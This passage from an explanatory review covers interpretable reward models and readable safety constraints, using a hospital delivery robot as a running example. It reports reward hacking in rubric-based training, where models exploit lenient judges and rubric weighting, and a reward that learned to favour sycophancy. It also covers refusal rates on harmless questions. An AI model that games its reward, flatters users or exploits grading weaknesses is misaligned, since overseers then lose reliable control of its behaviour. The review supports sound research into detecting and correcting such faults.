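The researchers also warn about leakage, which happens when a concept score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. For example, the readability score might also reflect an answer's length, if length helps to predict preferences. The formula would still add up, but the overseer would misread it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which covers language models rather than reward models, offers a partial remedy. Its method sends whatever the concepts leave out through a separate channel that people can inspect, and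 uses dropout in training to discourage the model from relying on that channel.

### Features found inside the network

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) look for concepts inside a language model instead of choosing them in advance. Their reward model, SARM, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers. These numbers are called features, and nearly all of them are zero at any moment. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable idea.

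SARM works in four steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues train the autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model as it reads about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text.
2. They discard the layers above the middle one, and attach a single weight w_i to each feature.
3. They fix the autoencoder, and train the weights and the remaining layers on preferences between answers.
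4. They collect passages that activate each feature and have GPT-4o write a label for it.

If z_i is the strength of feature i at the end of the answer, the grade is:

r(x, y) = Σ_i z_i w_i

For the larger version of Llama 3 that Zhang and colleagues used, the settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 can be active for any one answer. That is far fewer than the numbers in the network, but far more than the delivery robot's six rules. The labels also need checking. Here are four of the features they present, each with a passage that activated it.

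| GPT-4o's label | Weight | A passage that activated the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.00080 | Advice on making a program easier to maintain |
| Ethical considerations | +0.00071 | An invitation to ask further questions |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.00083 | A joke about people of three nationalities in a bar |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.00088 | Advice to delete the evidence of hacking |

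The second feature also responds to a warning about asking for sensitive information by email, which fits its label better. But if it responds to polite endings too, an overseer who raised its weight to make a chatbot more ethical might end up making the chatbot's sign-offs more polite.

To test the effect of changing a weight, Zhang and colleagues used one dataset to find the feature most closely associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and graded answers from another dataset. The grades of safe answers to safety questions rose clearly, while the other grades hardly moved. Since a weight affects only answers in which its feature is active, the feature was fairly selective. They didn't train a language model on the altered reward, so the test doesn't show that a chatbot would have become safer.

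Making the last step readable didn't reduce accuracy in the largest SARM. It scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a set of tests that compare a reward model's grades with known preferences, while a conventional reward model nearly twice its size scored 71.8. Replacing the autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer lowered the score to 68.4. Two smaller versions of SARM did worse than the conventional models, scoring 62.5 and 64.2.

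The reward model that scores higher on a benchmark isn't always the better one to train on, though. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic grading, describes a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on an earlier version of the benchmark but produced better language models. The comparison of reward trees with neural networks on the flying tasks showed a similar mismatch between accuracy and training results.

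Other work shows how loosely features can match the quality they are supposed to measure. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) build a reward model from a small set of sparse autoencoder features, training less than 1% as many parameters as usual. They looked up labels for the ten most prominent features in their truthfulness task and counted only four that directly concern whether a statement is correct. The ten include features for jokes and pranks, and for concluding statements.

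In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on a language model's activity during high-reward and low-reward reasoning, hoping to find features of good reasoning. The features separated the two groups well, with a score of 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but most of them reflected whether the solution was complete. Labeling those features "good reasoning" would have been wrong, even though they predicted the reward.

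Features can still help repair a reward model when their meaning is simple. *SteerRM* (2026) compares pairs of answers that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them without retraining the model. The pairs provide some evidence of what each feature measures, whereas a label written from a few passages does not.

### Written criteria

A third approach has a language model, the judge, apply criteria written in ordinary language. Dineen and colleagues divide three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 40 dimensions and 167 questions. Of these, 42 are yes-or-no gates, such as whether the answer avoids a particular kind of harm. The judge answers the rest with a letter from A (worth 1) to F (worth −1).

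If an answer fails any gate in a dimension, that dimension scores −1. Otherwise it gets the lowest of its letter grades. Each principle's score is the average over its dimensions, and the base grade is:

R = min(s_harmless, (s_helpful + s_honest + s_harmless) / 3)

Because the grade is the lowest score, a high helpfulness score can't make up for a low harmlessness score. For example, an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.6 for harmlessness has an average of 0.4, but its grade is −0.6. In a plain weighted sum like the one for the missed tablet, a high enough helpfulness score could have outweighed the −0.6.

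The language model writes a draft, reads a critique and then writes a revision. If R₁ is the draft's grade and R₂ is the revision's, the reward whenever the revision is better is:

r = R₁ + R₂ + 10 (R₂ − R₁)

The last term is meant to encourage real improvement, but it also rewards bad drafts. A revision graded 0.9 earns 2.7 points if the draft was graded 0.8, but 15.3 if the draft was harmful and graded −0.6. For the same revision, lowering the draft's grade by 1 adds 9 to the reward. Dineen and colleagues report that harmful drafts persisted after 100 training steps and expect longer training to improve them. The formula gives a reason to doubt that, though the run was too short to tell. Anyone can find this incentive for bad drafts by working through the formula by hand, which would be impossible if the reward were a neural network.

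The revisions, which the safety tests counted, did improve. The table compares QA-LIGN with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

| | QA-LIGN, 100 steps | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, six general tests | 18.7% | 34.9% | 18.4% |
| Unsafe answers, deliberate attacks | 51.8% | 67.3% | 43.0% |
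| Harmless requests refused | 0.67% | 4.8% | 6.5% |

QA-LIGN did much better than DPO for the same number of steps, but each of its steps needs more computation. By the researchers' formula, a step takes 167 × 5 × 16 = 13,360 calls to the judge.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues tried the approach on a larger scale in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026). They had a language model turn Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's scores on these criteria. To set the starting weights, they had three smaller language models rank answers using the constitution as a guide, and fitted a separate reward to each model's rankings.

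Some criteria can't be scored from a single answer. A chatbot that agrees with a patient might be sincere or sycophantic (agreeing in order to please). The researchers therefore remove the user's opinion from the question, ask the model again, and check whether its judgement has changed. This ties the label "sycophancy" to a test of behaviour, whereas the labels in SARM have no such test.

For the language model Gemma, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, although the constitution discourages sycophancy. The researchers saw this in the list of weights and replaced the positive weight with a penalty. After retraining, the model's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, even for kinds of text that weren't in the training data.

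They also retrained models with other weights. More weight on helpfulness made answers more helpful but also more harmful, and changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political lean with little effect on harmfulness. This is better evidence than a change in grades because it shows that changing a readable reward can predictably change the language model trained on it.

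However, the model was trained to imitate the highest-graded answer to each question, which the software picked from a fixed set. Unlike in reinforcement learning, the model couldn't search for new kinds of answer that would exploit a weakness in the criteria.

### An opaque judge with a readable rubric

Even when a rubric is clear, the model that applies it can be opaque. QA-LIGN uses the same language model as the judge and as the starting point for training. Dineen and colleagues chose a model without safety training because models with it often refuse to assess harmful text. They argue that 167 separate checks are hard to fool all at once, but one judge performs them all, so a weakness in that judge could affect many of them.

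*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges wrongly give credit. The researchers trained language models on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and compared the judge's decisions with those of three stronger models. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three stronger models rejected it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, 39% of newly credited medical criteria were credited wrongly early in training, and 65% at the end. With a stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was crediting a criterion that the answer only partly met. For instance, a judge might accept an answer that states the dose when the criterion requires both the dose and a warning about alcohol. An overseer who read only the rubric would assume that the chatbot was learning to give the warning.

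The judges' mistakes also depend on how hard the decision is. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from about 56% to 85% on the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Guessing would score 50%.

A stronger judge doesn't fix a bad rubric. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

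A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and less than 9% was on correctness and things to avoid. This imbalance is easy to see once someone adds up the weights, but the researchers used a language model to classify the criteria. The 500 questions they analysed had nearly 13,000 criteria, or about 26 each. At that rate, the full set of medical training questions would have more than 300,000, so a person could read any one of them but not all.

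### Does the explanation match what drives the grade?

Most existing reward models have neither concepts nor rubrics, so researchers have to explain them after training. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested a common way to do this on two publicly available reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention component, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word.

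Every component adds its output to a running total, and the last layer turns the final total into a grade. For Skywork, which has a single output, the grade can therefore be split exactly:

r = b + w·h₀ + Σ_j w·h_j

Here h₀ is the input, h_j is the output of component j, w is the weight vector of the last layer, and b is a constant. ArmoRM combines 19 objectives, so Nadaf used the average of their weight vectors as w. The 64 terms in the sum look like reward bars. Researchers call this breakdown linear attribution, but the components with the largest terms may not be the ones that matter most.

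To test this, Nadaf ran the reward model on the preferred answer but replaced one component's output with what that component had produced for the rejected answer. Nadaf then ran the rest of the network and measured how much the grade changed. If attribution were a good guide, the components with the largest terms would also cause the largest changes.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the 64 components. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

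| Type of answer pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Attribution did not predict causal importance in either model. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last MLP had the largest attribution, 5.60, but replacing the output of the late MLPs had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first MLP changed the grade by 30.31. Nadaf suggests that this is because other components can compensate for a late one, while all later components depend on the early ones.

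Nadaf acknowledges that each figure comes from only one pair of answers. The individual numbers could therefore change a lot with more pairs, but attribution failed in all six cases, so it would be surprising if it turned out to be a reliable guide.

The result doesn't apply directly to SARM or to rubrics. Both compute a grade as a weighted sum of scores for features or criteria, so changing a score changes the grade by exactly the amount its weight implies. The step from the text to the scores is opaque, so testing the whole explanation requires changing the text.

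In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to name behaviours, such as a more assertive tone, that might explain why an ordinary reward model graded one answer higher than another. Another language model then adds the behaviour to the lower-graded answer and removes it from the higher-graded one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower grade should rise and the higher one should fall.

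Both changes went in the right direction for 38% to 48% of the explanations, depending on the models involved, compared with 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. Some failures may have been caused by the rewriting rather than the explanation. But the explanations also predicted which answer the reward model preferred 82% to 92% of the time, so predicting a grade is much easier than identifying its cause, which an overseer needs to know to change the reward model's behaviour.

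### Reading by people

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its human interpretability, meaning whether people can understand and use it. The experiments on these reward models address faithfulness at most. They measure benchmark accuracy, the behaviour of retrained models, or the judgements of other language models. None reports whether a readable reward helped an overseer predict, check or correct anything.

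In one of the comparisons, Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel of three models against human graders in medicine and science. The panel agreed with the human graders about as much as the human graders agreed with one another. That supports the panel's grades, but the human graders were assessing answers rather than overseeing a reward.

Gaebler and colleagues come closest to demonstrating oversight, since they found a real fault in a list of weights and fixed it. But they had designed the criteria and knew from earlier research to expect sycophancy. A hospital manager looking through 89 weights might not notice that one had the wrong sign.

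Software can take over some of this checking. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a version of the reward in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights, and got similar results. This constraint would have prevented a positive weight on sycophancy even if no one had read the list. Someone still has to decide which behaviours are undesirable, and the judge still has to detect them.

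## How can safety constraints be added to a readable reward?

Giving sycophancy a negative weight stops a reward from favouring it, but doesn't limit how often a chatbot is sycophantic. To control how often something unwanted happens, designers can add a penalty to the reward or state a limit separately, as a constraint. Both are easy to read, but they behave differently when the rest of the reward changes.

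### A price on near-collisions

Suppose the hospital starts counting near-collisions, meaning moments when the robot comes so close that a visitor has to step aside. Apart from these, a trip through the corridor earns the robot 10 points and the detour earns 7. The robot has 0.4 near-collisions on an average corridor trip and 0.05 on an average detour. If each near-collision costs λ points, the routes are worth:

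corridor: 10 − 0.4λ

detour: 7 − 0.05λ

The detour is worth more when the penalty λ is above 8.57, because 0.35λ is then greater than 3. With a penalty of 10, the detour is worth 6.5 and the alternative is worth 6, so the robot takes the detour.

Suppose the hospital doubles the task rewards because deliveries have become more urgent. The routes now earn 20 and 14, and the threshold rises to 6 / 0.35 = 17.14. The robot returns to the corridor, which is now worth 16 against 13.5 for the other route, even though the penalty is still 10.

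A manager could therefore read the penalty correctly and still misjudge its effect. Whether 10 points is enough depends on the other rewards and on how often near-collisions happen on each route. Someone who approved the penalty last year would have no obvious reason to check it again, because that line of the reward hasn't changed.

The alternative is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an agent's task, made up of its states, actions, rewards and the chances of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost c to each step, which the software counts separately from the reward, and a limit d on the total. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the agent has to solve this problem:

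maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Let each near-collision have a cost of 1, and set the limit at 0.1 per trip. If the robot takes the corridor on a fraction p of its trips, it has to satisfy:

0.4p + 0.05(1 − p) ≤ 0.1

The largest p that satisfies the inequality is 1/7. The robot earns more in the corridor, so it goes that way as often as the inequality allows, which is one trip in seven. The rewards don't appear in the inequality, so doubling them doesn't change p.

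| Rule | Original rewards | Doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 10 | Always the detour | Always the corridor |
| Penalty of 20 | Always the detour | Always the detour |
| Average limit of 0.1 | Corridor on one trip in seven | Corridor on one trip in seven |
| Corridor closed to the robot | Always the detour | Always the detour |

### How a limit becomes a penalty

Most training software can only maximise a single number, so it has to turn the limit back into a penalty. It does this with a formula called the Lagrangian:

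L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose the agent chooses π to maximize L, and an opponent then chooses λ to minimize it. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C(π) − d is positive, and the opponent can make L as low as it likes by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than set λ to 0, which leaves J_R(π). The agent's best choice is therefore the highest-reward policy that keeps to the limit, which is also the solution to the original problem.

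The software reverses the order. It fixes λ, finds the best policy for that λ, and looks for the λ that gives the lowest result. With λ fixed, λd is a constant, so the agent trains on r − λc, an ordinary reward with a penalty. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that both orders give the same value for these problems. This holds when rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit, as the detour does here.

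For the hospital robot, L is 10 − 0.3λ for the corridor and 7 + 0.05λ for the detour. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 8.57, where both equal 7.43. A robot that takes the corridor on one trip in seven earns the same amount on average (7 + 3/7). The constraint therefore determines the threshold penalty, so nobody has to set it by hand. If the rewards double, the penalty becomes 17.14.

A fixed penalty of 8.57 would still not replace the limit. At that price both routes are worth the same, so an agent could take the corridor every time and lose nothing. The one-in-seven mixture comes from adjusting λ during training. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, describe the usual rule, which raises λ while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it while the policy keeps to it:

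new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η sets the size of the adjustment. When the robot uses the corridor, λ rises by 0.3η, and when it uses the detour, λ falls by 0.05η. One rise cancels six falls, so the robot spends a seventh of its training in the corridor. But if the engineers stop training while the robot is using the corridor, the finished policy could always take the corridor and have four times the permitted number of near-collisions. They therefore need to measure the finished policy's near-collisions, even though the limit was part of its training.

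### What a limit on an average allows

"No more than one near-collision in ten trips" is easier to understand than "minus 10 points", and a nurse can check it against a log. But it limits only the average. In 70 trips, the hospital robot makes 10 through the corridor, with 4 expected near-collisions, and 60 by the detour, with 3. The total of 7 meets the limit exactly, even though the expected rate in the corridor is four times the limit. A nurse who thought the limit applied to each trip would underestimate the risk in the corridor.

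Liu and colleagues' survey calls this a soft constraint. It lets an agent enter situations whose cost is far above the limit if it does so rarely enough. A hard constraint sets the limit at the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Both of the hospital robot's routes carry some risk, so a limit of zero would keep it in its dock. A more useful rule would apply the limit of 0.1 to each trip's expected near-collisions, which would rule out the corridor but allow the detour.

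The total usually discounts costs as well as rewards, so the limit allows more events than it appears to. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a near-collision 40 steps into a trip counts as 0.67 of one. If all near-collisions happened at that point, a discounted limit of 0.1 would allow about 0.15 per trip. Whoever writes the limit for overseers should therefore convert it into the actual number of events allowed.

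### Making a penalty large enough

Another approach is to keep the penalty inside the reward and prove that it is big enough. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, do this for tasks in which agents must reach a goal without breaking a safety condition. Their reward has four parts:

- α points for reaching the goal
- a guidance reward with weight β for getting closer to it
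- a penalty of λ points for breaking the safety condition
- a weight μ, zero or negative, on running costs such as time or fuel

A trip ends when the agents reach the goal, break the condition or run out of time. Ni and colleagues prove that the best policy for this reward is also the best policy for the constrained task if the system has no noise, rewards are not discounted, and the weights satisfy:

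λ > α, β = 0, μ > −α/τ

Here τ is the highest total running cost of any policy that meets all the constraints. The conditions ensure that every safe, successful trip scores above zero and every other trip scores zero or less. Suppose a delivery adds 10 points, a collision subtracts 11, and the slowest safe trip takes 90 steps. The running cost can then be up to 10/90, or about 0.11 points, per step. At 0.02 points per step, a safe detour of 90 steps scores 8.2. A trip with a collision scores below −1 even if the robot completes the delivery.

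The proof no longer holds when collisions happen by chance. With the robot's original collision risks of 2% in the corridor and 0.1% on the detour, and trips of 40 and 90 steps, the corridor is worth about 8.8 points and the detour about 8.2. The robot therefore chooses the corridor and hits someone on one trip in fifty. The penalty still makes any single collision a bad outcome, but at a 2% risk it is too small to outweigh the benefit of the shorter trip.

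Designers can't simply make the penalty enormous either, because that makes training unstable, according to Ni and colleagues. Setting the guidance reward to zero means the agents get no points until they reach the goal, so Ni and colleagues first have them solve easier versions of the task, which also provides an estimate of τ. In a simulated multi-agent environment, agents met the constraints more often with this design than with the environment's original reward. The reward is interpretable in the sense that a designer can explain why each weight lies in its range, which isn't possible for most hand-tuned rewards.

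### Learning constraints that people can read

People often follow safety rules they have never written down. Researchers try to recover these rules from demonstrations, much as inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward. They usually assume they know the task's reward, and look for rewarding things the expert could have done but never did.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer constraints from demonstrations. They assume that a demonstrator takes each permitted path ξ with probability proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is the path's total reward. Forbidding some paths makes the remaining ones more likely, so their method looks for the constraint that forbids the paths with the highest total probability without forbidding any path that a demonstrator took.

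Suppose this model gives a porter a 60% chance of taking the corridor, 30% of taking the detour and 10% of going through the basement. In all ten recordings, porters take the detour. Forbidding the basement would raise the detour's probability from 0.30 to 0.33, while forbidding the corridor would raise it to 0.75. Over ten recordings, forbidding the corridor makes the evidence about 9,500 times as likely, compared with about three times for forbidding the basement. The software therefore infers that the corridor is off limits.

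The inferred constraint can be as short as "no speeds above 100 km/h". Scobee and Sastry remove forbidden actions from the agent's options instead of penalising them, along with any action that is certain to lead to a dead end. But a single exception would prevent the method from inferring a ban, for example if one porter once ran through the corridor in an emergency. The method can also infer too many bans. Forbidding the basement as well would raise the detour's probability to 1, so without a stopping rule, the software would forbid everything the porters happened not to do.

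Listing every state and action works only for small problems. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network that estimates whether each action is permitted. The method worked for simulated robots with continuous movements, but people could no longer read the constraint. The network also never outputs exactly zero, which means it never completely forbids an action, so the researchers had to allow a small amount of violation in training.

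Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) kept the constraint readable in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*. A one-class tree learns from good examples alone, whereas an ordinary decision tree needs both good and bad ones. It finds where the expert's steps cluster on each feature and draws boxes around the clusters. The method turns the region outside the boxes into a list of rules joined by "or", and the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it breaks one. The agent then trains with the Lagrangian.

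In a small navigation example, the tree gave six rules. After training, the software removed the rules that the agent had rarely broken, on the grounds that they forbade places where it had no reason to go. The one remaining rule forbids y above 0.3 while x is between 0.1 and 0.7. It is easy to read, but the removed rules might matter for another task. If the hospital later put a charging point in an area covered by a removed rule, the robot would have a reason to go there, and no rule would forbid it.

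Baert and colleagues tested whether rules learned from one task or robot worked for another. In the "Goal" task, the robot drives to a place, and in the "Push" task, it pushes a box there. It must avoid hazards in both. "Point" and "Car" are two simulated robots.

| Rules learned from | Used for | Reward | Hazard cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | Point, Goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Car, Goal | Point, Goal | 12.2 | 41.0 |
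| Point, Push | Point, Goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Point, Push | Point, Push | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Point, Goal | Point, Push | 0.6 | 54.5 |

Rules transferred fairly well between robots doing the same task, although the hazard cost rose by nearly half. They transferred badly between tasks. The Push rules made the robot safer at Goal mainly by stopping it from reaching the goal, and the Goal rules doubled the hazard cost at Push. So the rules described both where the hazards were and how the expert behaved on one task.

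The paper's safety argument also has a gap. It relies on the safe region being convex, meaning that a straight line between any two safe points stays inside the region. Baert and colleagues state that joining boxes keeps the region convex, but the two boxes in their example form an L shape, which isn't convex.

*Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) lets a person take part while the software is forming the rules. An agent learns a policy in a traffic simulator, and the software picks out actions that the policy favours but the expert never took. A second program generalises from these actions to a rule in formal logic, such as "an action that takes the car off the road is invalid". The person can reject the rule, give a counterexample, or point the program towards an exception.

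The agent can still take "invalid" actions, though, because Symplex only adds a penalty to the reward for each rule, with larger penalties for newer rules. When Deane and Ray put a pothole in the road, the agent learned to leave the road briefly, accept the penalty and drive round it. A strict ban would have left it stuck. This flexibility is useful for social norms, which often have exceptions, but an overseer who read only the rule would think the agent could never leave the road. To know what the rule does, the overseer also has to know the size of its penalty. Deane and Ray presented a case study and did not test the system with users.

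### Correcting the reward or inferring the constraint

An agent under a constraint trains on the Lagrangian reward r − λc, so the software could learn the term −λc as a correction to the reward instead of learning the constraint and its multiplier separately. This simpler method performed well in earlier experiments. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined its disadvantages in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

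Two methods start with the same known reward r and the same expert. Inverse reward correction searches for a term Δr that makes the expert's behaviour optimal for r + Δr. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning searches for a cost c that makes the expert's behaviour optimal for r under a constraint. In the second method, any avoided action that would have earned more than the expert's choice must break the constraint, since the expert would otherwise have taken it. The constraint isn't needed to explain why the expert avoided the other actions.

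This sorting takes data. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, ε the permitted error, and R_max the largest reward. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the number of samples that guarantees the required accuracy is at most:

reward correction: 4γ²R_max²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

constraint inference: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²)

The constant σ gets larger when some avoided action was only slightly better than the expert's choice, because such cases are harder to classify. Ignoring constants, the upper bound on the data needed is higher for constraint inference by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The bounds compare what the theory can guarantee, not how much data each method needs in practice.

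Yue and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the extra data with two paths. The unsafe path earns a reward of 2 but passes through a dangerous state, while the safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path. Reward correction can explain this choice by subtracting 1.5 in the dangerous state, which reduces the unsafe path's reward to 0.5. In a new environment, where the unsafe path earns 2.5 and the safe path earns 0.5, the same correction leaves the unsafe path with 1, so the agent takes it. With constraint inference, the agent instead learns that the dangerous state is forbidden regardless of the rewards.

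Such a correction is like the hospital robot's penalty of 10, except that software chose the number. Its size is based on what was needed to outweigh the advantage of an unsafe action in one environment. Yue and colleagues prove that the correction fails in a new environment whenever the change raises the value of an unsafe action, relative to the alternatives, by more than the margin the correction left.

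Yue and colleagues also prove that, for hard constraints, a learned cost keeps the agent away from forbidden actions in the new environment. The guarantee covers only forbidden actions that earn more than the expert's choice in both environments. If an action didn't earn more in the original environment, the software had no evidence that it was forbidden, so the guarantee doesn't cover it even if it earns more in the new one. The guarantee doesn't hold for soft constraints, because a costly action may happen rarely enough or late enough in a new environment to stay under the limit. Yue and colleagues argue that a separate cost is still better in that case because changes in the reward don't distort it.

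Forbidding everything that the expert didn't do is enough for safety, so they also ask when the transferred constraint still allows a nearly optimal policy. Their bound on the loss grows with the error in the learned cost, the difference in how the two environments respond to actions, and the effect of the new rewards. The bound assumes that the true constraint is the same in both environments and that the agent explores every permitted state.

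Reward correction and constraint inference were both tested in four small grids in which an agent had to reach a target without entering forbidden cells. The agent's moves were random 5% of the time in the original grids and 10% in the new ones. The reward for reaching the target was 1 in the original grids and 2, 7, 7 and 15 in the new ones. Reward correction learned faster in the original grids but produced unsafe policies in the new ones. With constraint inference, violations in the new grids fell towards zero and the reward approached the expert's.

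The grids confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it would cause problems in practice. Multiplying the main reward by up to 15 while keeping the correction fixed is a severe test of a penalty. A hospital that moved its robot to a similar ward and kept the same rewards might see no difference between the methods.

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove that a reward fitted to many people's choices ranks every safe trip above every unsafe one if everyone dislikes unsafe behaviour strongly enough. The proof requires a safety penalty K greater than 2L times the largest task reward in one step, where L is the number of steps. For a 90-step trip with a largest reward of 10, K has to be more than 1,800. But when Lin and Brown added such a learned reward to the reward for a new task, the results depended heavily on how the two were weighted. The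 learned reward also picked up the personal goals of whoever had supplied the most choices. They had better results when they learned a set of safe skills from the choices and let the agent combine only those.

Separately learned constraints can also fail to transfer from one machine to another. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that a careful expert avoids both accidents and every situation in which an accident has become inevitable. Demonstrations can't distinguish the two, so the software learns to forbid both, and the point at which an accident becomes inevitable depends on the machine. A robot travelling at 1 metre a second that slows by 0.5 metres a second each second needs a metre to stop. With brakes four times as strong, it needs 25 centimetres. Demonstrations with the first robot would teach the software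 to forbid moving towards a person at that speed from less than a metre away. That distance depends on the robot's brakes, but a reader would probably think the rule was meant for visitors' comfort.

Qadri and colleagues proved this for an ideal learner and tested it on two simulated cars, one agile and one sluggish, using about 200 demonstration tasks. The learned constraints resembled the sets of doomed states calculated for each car. A constraint learned from a sluggish machine makes an agile one needlessly cautious, but one learned from a very agile machine does little harm to a sluggish one, because training can work out the extra margin. The researchers suggest learning constraints from several machines and keeping only what they have in common, which should come closer to describing the accident itself.

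### Safety limits for language models

In 2024, developers of language models tried separate constraints with Safe RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). People judged the helpfulness and safety of answers separately. The method fitted a reward model to the helpfulness judgements and a cost model to the safety judgements, then trained the language model to maximise the reward under a limit on the cost. Lin and Brown note that Safe RLHF and a 2025 successor both need someone to separate the two kinds of judgement in advance. An overseer gets two scores instead of one, but each still comes from an opaque network.

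Girgis and colleagues make the limits easier to read by setting the cost of an answer to 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the share of answers that break the rule. A hospital could write "no more than 1% of answers may give a dose without a warning", and training would adjust the multiplier to meet that limit.

Girgis and colleagues also found a complication in GRPO, the training method that grades each answer relative to others in its group. If the software combines the reward and the costs before this comparison, the multipliers act on quantities with different spreads. For example, if the reward has a standard deviation of 2 within a group and the violations have one of 0.1, equal weights give the reward 20 times the effective weight of the violations. This ratio shifts whenever the spreads change, so they standardise each part separately before combining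 them. In a grid world, a driving benchmark and a set of mathematics problems, this kept the agents closer to their limits, with equal or better task performance.

A 1% limit on dangerous answers is still a limit on an average. If one question in a hundred is about overdoses, a chatbot could answer all of those dangerously and still meet the limit, as long as it answered everything else safely. The hospital would need a separate limit for questions about overdoses.

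*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) makes the safety judgements themselves easier to inspect. A language model labels each question's topic and nine yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the question asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn these labels into one of five verdicts, and a fixed ranking of those verdicts determines which of two answers is better. The software stores every step, so anyone can recompute the preference without running the language model again.

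For example, a nursing student might ask how a paracetamol overdose damages the liver for a class. The topic is sensitive, but the question is educational and doesn't ask for a method, so the rules rank an answer above a refusal. If the language model wrongly labels the question as a request for instructions, the same rules rank the refusal higher. An auditor who disagrees with the result can find the label that caused it.

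Software confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same labels. It also found that 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of labels match no rule, so the system gives no verdict for them. The labels are less dependable than the rules. Lyu and Rahmani compared a language model's labels for 200 questions with the majority view of six people. The model was always right about whether the questions it labelled were fictional, but only 76% right about whether a question asked for steps, and all 43 of its mistakes about steps were false alarms. The eight questions it failed to label were all among the 22 marked as harmful questions about self-harm, where an auditor would most want a record.

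They then trained a language model on 465 of the resulting preferences. After training, its refusal rate had fallen from 45.2% to 40.8% on harmless questions that resembled unsafe ones, and from 86.1% to 85.0% on toxic requests. The rules determined which answers the training favoured, but they didn't guarantee how the trained model would behave, and it still didn't refuse about one toxic request in seven. Lyu and Rahmani state that they did not test whether the records help human auditors find more errors or make better decisions.

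### A proposal for rewards that people can edit

If a safety rule is part of a trained network, correcting it usually means retraining the network, and the correction doesn't carry over to the next model. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose learning the reward as a separate object that people can inspect, edit and reuse. The software would learn the reward from examples of expert behaviour, without training an agent at the same time. The reward would score situations by how closely they resemble those examples.

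Groups of programs would then search the reward for faults, and an expert would review the most important faults. Before the expert approved a fix, it would have to pass a new round of attacks and a set of tests on behaviour known to be good. For example, if the hospital found that the reward scored blocking a lift door too highly, an engineer could add counterexamples and check that ordinary lift trips still scored well.

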